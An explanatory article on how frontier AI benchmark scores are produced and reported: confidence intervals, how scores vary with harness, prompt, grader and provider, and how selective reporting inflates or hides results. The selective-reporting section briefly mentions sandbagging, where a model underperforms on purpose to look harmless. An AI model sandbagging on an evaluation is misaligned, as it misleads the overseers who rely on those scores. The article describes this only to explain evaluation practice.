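# How score ranges are chosen and reported in frontier AI evaluations, and what guards against selective reporting

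## What a benchmark score is, and three meanings of its range

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. AI researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do and to compare models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the classic recipe, which is to split the data into a training set and a test set, let model builders do anything they like with the training set, and rank the models on the test set. Benchmark results have influenced funding and interest in AI for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a poor result on a 1987 speech benchmark helped cause a long slump in AI research, and a 2012 result on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, helped end it.

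Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) release each new model with a long table of scores. A score often comes with a range, a word that has several meanings. Every range depends on choices about what to test, how to test it and what to report. People sometimes make these choices before seeing any results and sometimes afterwards, when their choices can make a model look better than it is or hide a dangerous capability.

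### How a score arises

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, has 198 items, each with four possible answers. The harness is the software that puts the items to the model, gives it tools and collects its answers. For a multiple-choice question it does little more than wrap the question in an instruction and save the reply. For a programming task it may give the model a command line, run whatever commands the model writes, feed the results back and repeat until the model hands in its work. (Many evaluators say "scaffold" for this software.)

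A grader then marks each output. The grader can be a few lines of code that check for the letter of the right answer, a test suite that runs the program the model wrote, or a second language model that compares a long answer with a marking scheme. Finally, the evaluator averages the marks. A model that gets 150 of the 198 questions right scores about 76 per cent.

Even the averaging step involves a choice when the model has several tries at each item. OpenAI's release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives two scores for the model on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. On the same tasks, Astra solved 88.0 per cent in a single attempt and 99.2 per cent within four.

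The set-up is everything that can vary while the model and the items stay the same, including the prompt, the harness, the tools, the compute budget, the provider (the company whose servers run the model) and the grader. The research organisation Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond. Each gave the model a different instruction, and their default temperatures (a setting for how much randomness goes into the output) were 0, 0.5 and 1. These differences mattered little on such a simple test. One model scored between 74 and 80 per cent across prompts and temperatures, and chance could explain that difference because the test has only 198 questions. The choice of harness can matter far more on tasks where the model works with tools.

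Elicitation means adjusting the prompts, tools and compute to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a good reason to do this: an evaluator who uses a prompt that suits a model badly learns little about what the model could do with a better one. (NAAIMES is a network of ten governments and government bodies that work on AI measurement.) But elicitation takes many trial runs, and each run yields a score. Someone then picks one of these as the headline score, the figure that a report presents as its main result.

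### Who publishes scores and who relies on them

Developers publish scores on release pages and in system cards, and their incentives differ between the two. Release pages address customers, so a high score helps sell the model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on compute to score well on a single benchmark. System cards are longer documents that describe a model's safety tests, and a high score there can be unwelcome because it may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers tests under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its evaluations by the danger threshold each one helps to assess.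 Based on that assessment, OpenAI placed both new models at its "Critical" level for cyber security but only the larger one at "High" for AI self-improvement, according to passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Government bodies also test models and write guidance for others who do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has opened a programme that runs volunteers' models on data the developers never see, as described in its road map (NIST, 2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the people who use evaluation reports. Eriksson and colleagues explain that benchmarks also help regulators decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act and so carry extra duties.

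Independent evaluators include Epoch AI, the ARC Prize Foundation, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* calls the Artificial Analysis index a scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. Outside testers have less control over what they are testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

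### Three meanings of "range"

An invented example helps distinguish the three meanings of range. A developer tests a model called Heron on DeskBench, a benchmark of 400 office tasks. Heron gets 280 right, and the developer announces a headline score of 70 per cent.

The developer could report a confidence interval beside this score. The 400 items are a sample of possible office tasks, and another 400 of the same sort would have given a slightly different score. For Heron, the usual calculation gives an interval from about 65.5 to 74.5 per cent. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* points out that evaluators need to state what "the true value" refers to. It could be Heron's performance on exactly these 400 items or on the wider stock of similar ones, and the second gives a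 wider interval. In practice, the interval helps prevent readers from making too much of small differences. When Artificial Analysis (2026) found Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of Claude Opus 5 on one test of office work, it added that the lead was "within the confidence interval", so chance could account for it.

The spread across set-ups is the distance between the highest and lowest scores that one model gets under different reasonable set-ups. If Heron scores 52 per cent with a plain harness, 61 with a larger compute budget, 66 with better tools and 70 with the developer's own harness, the spread is 18 points. Adding more items to the benchmark would narrow the confidence interval but not the spread, which comes from the differences in set-up. Real spreads can be much larger. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, the same model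 scores from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent, depending on which of two harnesses was used and how much reasoning the testers allowed. ARC Prize accepts both harnesses. It uses its standard harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and the other to find out how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

The task range of a claim is the set of tasks over which somebody claims a given performance (in cyber security a "range" is also a simulated network for practising attacks). DeskBench has three subgroups of items, and Heron does very unevenly on them:

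| Subgroup | Items | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Letters | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| Contracts | 80 | 26 | 32.5% |
| All items | 400 | 280 | 70% |

These subgroups form a partition, meaning every item falls in exactly one of them. If the developer claims that Heron "does office work", the task range is the whole benchmark and the score is 70 per cent. If it claims only that Heron "handles spreadsheets and letters", the range shrinks to 320 items and the score rises to 79 per cent, even though Heron's answers are the same.

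A task range can also shrink for practical reasons. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. In November 2026, OpenAI compared its GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model had stepped in. Readers can't tell from the two averages whether those nine tasks were harder than the rest.

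A developer can publish any one of these ranges and leave out the other two. "Heron scores 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 65.5 to 74.5" is accurate, but it omits that a plain harness lowers the score to 52, far below the interval, and that Heron fails about two contracts in three. The interval may even make matters worse, because readers may assume that it covers all the uncertainty. Published figures have the same gaps. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a plus-or-minus figure for most scores, all under one stated group of settings. ARC Prize's table for Astra covers twelve set-ups but has no intervals. OpenAI's release table for the same model has neither intervals nor a spread, and according to a note beneath it, each score is the maximum at any level of reasoning effort.

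### Selective reporting and what it is not

Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. Heron's developer would be reporting selectively if it tried four set-ups and published only the 70, or if it dropped contracts after seeing the contract score. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer might prefer a low score and publish only the 52. Eriksson and colleagues discuss "sandbagging", deliberate underperformance on a test, as one way to make a model look harmless. Selective reporting can have the same effect without any change to the model if the developer publishes only the runs with weak elicitation.

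Selective reporting differs from fraud in that every published number is genuine. An auditor can catch an invented or altered result by rerunning the test. But rerunning the test that produced Heron's 70 would give a score near 70 again, so the auditor needs a list of the unpublished runs to detect the selection.

Contamination is a separate problem. It occurs when a benchmark's items were in the model's training data, so the model may recall answers instead of working them out. Eriksson and colleagues recount a case from 2023 in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems that a contest website had added before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. Contamination makes a score unreliable even when the evaluator runs only one test and publishes everything. Keeping test items secret guards against contamination, but it doesn't stop a developer from running the test five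 times and reporting only the best result.

Of the practices that resemble selective reporting, ordinary summarising is the hardest to distinguish from it, because every report leaves things out. For example, OpenAI's release page gives Astra's score on a mathematics benchmark as 98 per cent in the opening text and 97.6 per cent in the table below, which is harmless rounding. A useful test is whether the author would have left out the same things if the results had gone the other way. Outsiders can rarely apply this test with confidence, because they cannot see the unreported alternatives or the author's motive.

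Astra's best-known score is a case of this kind. OpenAI's table puts 99.9 per cent for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 next to 7.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models used different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that TNW had repeated the comparison without the caveat. OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote. It had reported earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the same kind of harness tripled Sol's scores, so the gap would probably be much smaller if both models used the same harness. A reader who sees only the table gets the wrong idea of how much the model improved, though it is hard to call this concealment when OpenAI published the missing information itself.

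### Choices made before and after the results

Picking the highest-scoring set-up after seeing the results tends to overstate a model's performance, even when the set-ups are equally good. Suppose now that Heron's long-run score is 66 per cent under each of the four set-ups, but chance variation between runs produces scores of 64, 65, 66 and 69. A developer who named one set-up in advance is as likely to score below 66 as above it, and over many such tests the errors roughly cancel. A developer who chooses afterwards will report the 69, and will report the highest score in later tests too. Either developer could report a 69, but only the one who chooses afterwards will routinely report scores that are too high. The confidence interval for a score chosen this way is also unreliable, because its calculation assumes that the run wasn't selected for its high score.

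The same applies to task ranges. If the developer had said beforehand that it would test only spreadsheets and letters, 79 per cent would be a fair estimate for a modest claim. If it drops contracts after seeing them fail, it has based the claim on the same items that are the only evidence for it. The weak result on contracts may be partly bad luck and the strong result on letters partly good luck, so dropping contracts afterwards removes the bad luck from the score but keeps the good.

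This problem arises constantly in elicitation, since nobody can find the best prompt without looking at results. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators try things out on a handful of items, tune their settings on a second, much larger group, and take the reported score from a third group that they have not looked at during tuning. It lists failing to keep these groups separate among the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

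Forbidding every late choice would be too strict, because harnesses have bugs, some items have wrong answer keys, and evaluators should fix the faults they find. OpenAI's account of the two settings begins with the company puzzled by a low score, and it may well be right that the original harness held the model back. But developers are more puzzled by low scores than by high ones. If they look for faults only after a disappointing score, published scores will drift upwards even when every repair is justified.

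The two standard defences against selective reporting are borrowed from other sciences. Pre-registration means depositing a time-stamped plan of the tests and analyses before seeing the results, so that outsiders can check which choices came first. A multiplicity correction sets a stricter threshold for each test when there are many tests, because a developer who runs twenty comparisons can expect some to look impressive by chance. Neither defence helps if a choice was biased from the start. For example, a developer who knows from earlier models that contracts are a weak spot can register a plan that leaves them out and then follow it exactly.

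## Confidence intervals for sampling error

Even if a developer settles every choice in advance and publishes every run, the score still depends partly on luck because the test items are only a sample. Statisticians call this sampling error and use it to calculate the width of a confidence interval.

### The standard error of a proportion

Suppose a model would answer a fraction p of all items of some kind correctly, and an evaluator picks n of them at random. Each mark is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average mark is p. The variance of a mark is its average squared distance from p. A right answer lies 1 − p above the average and a wrong answer lies p below it, which gives p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², or simply p(1 − p). Variances of independent marks add up, so the total over n items has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the score divides the variance by n², leaving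 p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The model's true success rate, p, is unknown, so the evaluator uses the observed score instead. For a score of 85 per cent on 198 items (the size of GPQA-Diamond), the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 percentage points. With enough items, the scores from repeated samples follow a bell curve, and 95 per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore 85 plus or minus 5, roughly 80 to 90. Halving its width would take four times as many items, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items.

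These statistics are old, but few people applied them to language models until recently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explained them to AI researchers and criticized the field's "highest number is best" mentality. He asked evaluators to report the number of items and the standard error with every score. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was one of the few that already gave intervals, but Miller thought some were too narrow and others too wide. Some were too wide because Meta used the formula above even for tests that award partial credit, where marks vary less than p(1 − p) implies. The intervals that were too narrow came from reading tests, which violate another of the formula's assumptions.

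### Items that come in clusters

Adding up the variances is valid only if the question scores are independent. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Ten questions about one passage therefore provide less information than ten questions about ten different passages.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists already used. For every pair of items in the same cluster, the evaluator subtracts the average score from each item's score and multiplies the two results. The evaluator then sums these products, divides by n², and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If the model tends to get both items of a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages,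 the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 points from the simple formula. The ratio was 1.9 on a maths test with each question in ten languages and 1.1 on another reading test.

An evaluator can also estimate the effect of clustering before running anything. Clustering multiplies the variance by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster. The correlation ρ is 0 if items in a cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are interchangeable. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on school maths problems built from templates, with many variants of each. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The simple formula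 gave intervals about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but in the second case only about half of them contained the true value. With ρ at 0.74, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.66, so those 100 problems gave about the same precision as 13 independent ones.

Clustering matters less when the sources are more varied. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and differences between projects explain only about 3 per cent of the variance in a typical system's results. Even so, Qiu calculated that 40 tasks from two projects estimate a score only about as precisely as 26 tasks picked at random.

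Clustered standard errors are reliable only with a fair number of clusters. Qiu also tested a related method that resamples whole clusters and measures how much the score varies. Its nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 85 per cent of the time with ten templates, 53 per cent with two software projects and never with one, since a single project gives no information about how projects differ. Widening the simple interval using a ρ estimated from other data restored coverage to between 93 and 98 per cent, except for scores that count the best of 16 attempts.

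### Two models on the same items

Most readers want to know whether one model is better than another. When both models have answered the same items, the common shortcut of checking whether their intervals overlap discards information.

Suppose model A gets 168 of 198 items right and model B gets 157, a lead of 5.6 points for A. If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the lead is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 3.8 points. The interval for the lead then runs from −2 to 13, so the models could be equal. But both models got the same 153 items right and the same 26 wrong, and those items don't favour either model. Of the remaining 19, A alone solved 15 and B alone solved 4. The evaluator can account for this overlap by taking the difference in marks on each item and calculating the standard error of the average difference, which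 is 2.2 points. The interval narrows to about 1.3 to 9.8, so A is probably better.

Pairing helps because the same items tend to be hard for different models, so an unusually hard batch lowers both scores but barely changes the difference between them. Miller calls the gain "free", but it requires item-by-item results, which outsiders often lack. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) re-examines nine models' scores on MMLU, a knowledge test of 14,042 questions, but had only overall accuracies to work with. After a multiplicity correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could have been due to chance. A paired test would probably have distinguished more of these neighbours.

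Even with pairing, small benchmarks cannot reliably detect small differences between models. Miller calculated that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, an evaluator needs 969 items for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true lead of 3 points. With 198 items, the smallest lead that an evaluator could detect that reliably was 13.2 points with one run per item and 7.5 points with ten. His example assumes evenly spread difficulty. An evaluator could detect a smaller lead between two strong models that disagree on few items, but many of the gaps that developers announce are smaller still.

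### Several runs of each item

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass an item once and fail it the next time. Repeating each item K times and averaging the marks reduces this noise. The variance of the score then has two parts:

Variance = (variation between items + average noise within an item / K) / n

Increasing K, the number of runs per item, reduces only the part of the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Running each item twice then cuts the total variance by a third, and unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds.

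Repeated runs may narrow confidence intervals only modestly on real benchmarks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80 per cent of the problems, which left little noise to remove. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by 14 per cent for the typical model and by 23 per cent at most. The study used a low temperature, and repetition may narrow intervals more at higher temperatures.

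Lowering the temperature to zero takes less computation than repeated sampling, but it turns noise within items into variation between items, which repetition cannot reduce. For example, if a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time, at temperature zero it will always get the first right and the second wrong. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) recommends a temperature of zero, whereas Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that setting.

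The two sides disagree partly about what to measure. Blackwell and colleagues wanted to know what score a rerun of the same test would produce, so they calculated a prediction interval, a range for future results. On 100 questions about compass directions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 83 per cent, and at temperature zero its prediction interval was less than one point wide within 30 repeats. For the same score and number of questions, the simple formula gives a confidence interval about 15 points wide. Both figures can be right, because a model can score nearly the same each time it takes a test and still score quite differently on other questions.

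### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Much of the confusion about repeated runs comes from not saying which true value the interval estimates. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the benchmark's own items, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all potential items like them.

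Benchmark accuracy concerns only the items in the benchmark, so the choice of items adds no uncertainty. The only uncertainty comes from variation between repeated runs of the same item, and a model that answered every item the same way each time would have an interval of zero width. For generalized accuracy, both the choice of items and the variation between runs count. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 passed 59.6 per cent of 495 runs (99 problems, five times each). The 95 per cent interval was 4.1 points wide for those 99 problems and 18.2 points wide for problems of that kind in general. Treating the 495 runs as 495 independent items would give a width of 8.6 points, which is wrong for both measures.

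NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, similarly notes that the simple formula gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions even when there is only weak evidence that one is better at such questions in general. Which accuracy matters depends on the claim. A developer checking whether an update broke anything on a fixed test needs benchmark accuracy, while a claim that a model is good at science is about generalized accuracy.

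NIST also tried a more ambitious method, the generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each item a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the odds of a right answer. The evaluator assumes that all the difficulties come from one distribution, usually a bell curve, rather than estimating each one separately. Answers from many models then help to show how hard each item is, which makes the estimate for any single model more precise.

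This approach relies on assumptions that could be false. If difficulties fall into two clumps, for instance, a single bell curve describes them badly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in a mixed model for clustered items. The model uses one figure for how strongly clusters differ, which is only an average if some passages have near-duplicate questions and others do not. Miller's clustered standard error avoids this problem by taking the correlations directly from the data.

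NIST compared the methods in simulations and on 22 frontier models, using GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). When its assumptions held, the mixed model gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. It also showed features of the benchmarks that an average hides. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. On the task about reading tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the task about spotting invalid arguments, their accuracy varied less between questions,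 but they were less consistent on each one.

### Small counts

The bell curve is a poor approximation when there are few results. If a model fails all ten of its attempts, p is 0, the standard error is 0 and the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though the model might succeed on a later attempt. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that the usual intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 items, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time.

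An exact binomial interval avoids the bell curve. For 3 successes in 10, its lower end is the success rate at which 3 or more successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. Its upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would be that rare. Exact intervals contain the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, and usually more often, so they are somewhat wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval, an improved approximation, or a Bayesian one. For 198 items at 85 per cent, the Wilson interval runs from about 79 to 89, so the choice hardly matters there. With ten runs it does:

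| Result | Simple formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 28% | 0 to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 2 to 58% | 11 to 60% | 7 to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 30 to 90% | 31 to 83% | 26 to 88% |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the simulation three times and was the first to do so. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not complete it in any of its ten runs. AISI then received a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version of the same model saved at another point in its development). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the simulation in six of ten attempts.

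The number of completions doubled from three to six, but the two exact intervals share most of their length. If both checkpoints had the same true completion rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 37 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test (a standard method for comparing small counts). An evaluator would need roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent. The counts alone therefore cannot show that the later checkpoint is better. AISI has other grounds for thinking it is, because the later checkpoint also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

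The same caution applies to comparisons between developers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 attempts on this simulation, but ten runs are too few to distinguish that result from the later checkpoint's six.

The counts show that both checkpoints can complete the simulation, and that neither is likely to have a true success rate much below 7 per cent. For an institute worried about dangerous capabilities, this may be the more important finding, because an attacker can try again after a failure. The ten failures in the top row of the table are weak evidence that a model is safe, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31 per cent.

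All ten attempts were at the same simulation, so the intervals in the table describe only how often a checkpoint would complete that simulation under AISI's conditions. They can't be used to calculate an interval for company networks in general, because the benchmark has only one item. AISI also warns that its simulations lack the active defenders a real network may have. The shaded bands in AISI's charts run from the worst attempt to the best. Adding attempts can widen these bands but never narrow them, whereas a confidence interval tends to narrow with more attempts.

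### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval for sampling error treats the marks and the set-up as fixed, so it leaves out variation from different prompts or graders, as well as faults in the benchmark. If 8 of 198 answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 96 per cent. A benchmark ten times as large with the same share of wrong keys will give a narrower interval, but it will still be centred on 96 per cent.

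An interval for generalized accuracy also depends on the items being roughly a random sample from a larger pool, and benchmark makers rarely choose them that way. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems on a website and admit that treating them as a random sample is an idealisation. Qiu found that picking software projects with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each had contributed, lowered the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 3 to 4 points. Running more tasks chosen this way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

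## How far scores move with the test set-up

A confidence interval calculated from the test items applies to only one set-up. To see how a different set-up would affect the score, evaluators change one stage, keep the rest fixed, and measure again. Testing a new prompt or harness requires new answers from the model. Evaluators can test a new grader by re-marking stored answers, so any change in the score must come from the grader.

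### Rerunning the same set-up

Scores also vary when the set-up stays the same, and comparisons between set-ups have to allow for this. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of 95 tasks that require software tools, 23 times with identical settings. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent, with a mean of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. This is about as much variation as chance could produce, since a mean of 69.4 per cent allows a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points if the tasks pass or fail independently. The small excess may also be chance, or a fault may have affected many tasks at once in some runs.

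Part of the variation comes from the grader. LiveMCPBench's default grader is a language model that writes new criteria for each task and then uses them to mark the work, so the same work can pass one time and fail the next. Vaghasiya and colleagues did not re-mark stored runs, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of the variation comes from the grader and how much from the model under test.

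Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee repeatable scores either. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have produced the same answers every time. Accuracy still varied by up to 15 per cent between runs.

### Prompt, harness and tools

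Rewording a prompt usually moves a current model's score by a few points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found average accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent across four prompts on MMLU, the knowledge test. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* (2026) reports shifts of 5 to 9 points on four knowledge, science and engineering benchmarks. The same prompt change could raise scores on one type of task and lower them on another.

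Prompts have much larger effects when models misinterpret them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on eight cyber security benchmarks with 48,662 questions, varying one setting at a time where possible. The prompt for one benchmark, CyberMetric, shows the answer format with a placeholder. Four of the ten models returned mostly empty replies, copied the placeholder or continued the instructions. The worst affected scored 90.9 points below comparable models. All four gave valid answers without the placeholder.

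The harness matters more on tasks that take many steps. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and moved the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, by 17 models under six harnesses. Some harnesses suited particular models better than others, and Messing estimated the standard deviation of this effect at 3.5 points.

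Taking away a model's tools can lower its score even more. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 74 to 38 per cent on MatSciBench, a materials science benchmark, when it had no tools. Whether a test should allow tools depends on its purpose. ARC Prize's testing policy turns them off by default and rules out web search in particular, because a search could leak the secret puzzles.

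### Compute budget and provider

A compute budget can limit how much text a model produces, and too low a limit can stop it from answering at all. SecEval, another cyber security benchmark, allows five tokens (word fragments) per answer, but the Microsoft service that hosts GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3 per cent because the grader counted a few letters in the error messages that happened to match the correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4 per cent. RedSage-Bench similarly cuts each answer off at the first line break. Qwen3.6's first line break came during its preliminary reasoning, and letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points.

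The raw output would show that these settings are unsuitable, but readers can't detect them from the score alone. Legitimate budget choices can also change scores a lot. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

The provider can also affect the score, especially for open models, which many companies host. Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA-Diamond through a range of providers, averaging four runs each, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers short or rejected requests when they were busy. In one case, the setting for how much a model reasons was lost between an intermediary and Amazon's service, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Providers had more trouble with a recent model than with an established one, which matters because evaluators want to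 test models as soon as they come out. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it does not normally do, so the gaps are probably larger than in a careful evaluation.

Even the interface through which the harness calls the model can affect scores. Epoch AI cites a claim by the developer MiniMax that using its own interface instead of the generic one raised a score on tau-bench, a customer service test, by 23 points. OpenAI reports that its own interface raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3 points.

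### Grader

Graders differ most in how they treat answers that don't follow the required format. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) studied the official marking code of eight benchmarks that combine images and text. One of them, MMAD, has multiple-choice questions about industrial parts. When a reply names no option, MMAD's code picks the option with the most similar spelling, so a model that answered "The object is a nail" to a yes-or-no question got credit for "Yes".

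Hasan and Lwowski re-marked five open models' stored answers to 1,670 of MMAD's yes-or-no questions, counting replies without a clear option letter as wrong. One model's score fell from 65.6 to 44.4 per cent and another's from 74.1 to 52.2. The other three always gave a clear letter, so their scores did not change. Neither rule was accurate. Human readers who checked 110 of the unclear replies found that the model had chosen an option in only 23 per cent of them, yet the original spelling rule marked 72 per cent correct. The stricter rule failed the 17 per cent that gave the right answer in words. Scores can vary even when replies are clearly formatted, as one reasoning model's score moved by 9.5 points depending on whether the code used the first or the last option letter in its output.

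A score can change greatly depending on how unreadable answers are counted. In a task from another cyber security benchmark, the model Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. The official code left out the unreadable answers, which gave the model a score of 100 per cent. Berriche and colleagues counted them as wrong, which lowered the score to 0.2 per cent.

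Language models used as graders also add variation. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, took two models' answers to 500 prompts and had GPT-4.1 judge which answer was better, using eight different sets of instructions. The tested model's score stayed between 49.4 and 53.9 on a 100-point scale. Repeating the default instructions changed the outcome on 21.2 per cent of prompts, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so the score moved by only about a point. Even a point can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Three identical runs placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th of 28.

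Errors that consistently favour or penalise certain behaviour do not cancel out in this way. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 marked attempts from four tool-use benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with 92 of the verdicts. In one disputed case, a customer asked to return two orders, and the model handed the case to a human without returning them. The attempt passed because the expected result was an unchanged database.

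### Why more items do not help

Messing combines these sources of variation in one formula. Suppose an evaluator uses N items, V prompts, M graders and R runs of each combination. Leaving out temperature and the terms for interactions (such as an item that is hard only under one prompt), the variance of the average score is:

Variance = items / N + prompts / V + graders / M + noise / (N × V × M × R)

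Each word stands for the variance from that source, and a harness counts as a kind of prompt. A larger N shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle two. An evaluator with one harness and one grader has V = 1 and M = 1, so those two terms stay at full size however many items the benchmark has. Because every item passes through the same harness, a harness that happens to suit the model raises the whole average, and adding items does not cancel the error.

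Suppose the score of Heron, the invented model that scored 70 per cent, varies between harnesses with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, Messing's estimate for Terminal-Bench. The table leaves out all other set-up effects. Its last column gives the share of items-only intervals that would contain Heron's average score over all harnesses.

| Items | 95% interval from items alone | Interval including harnesses | Share containing the average |
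|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points | ±11.3 points | 88% |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | ±7.4 points | 55% |
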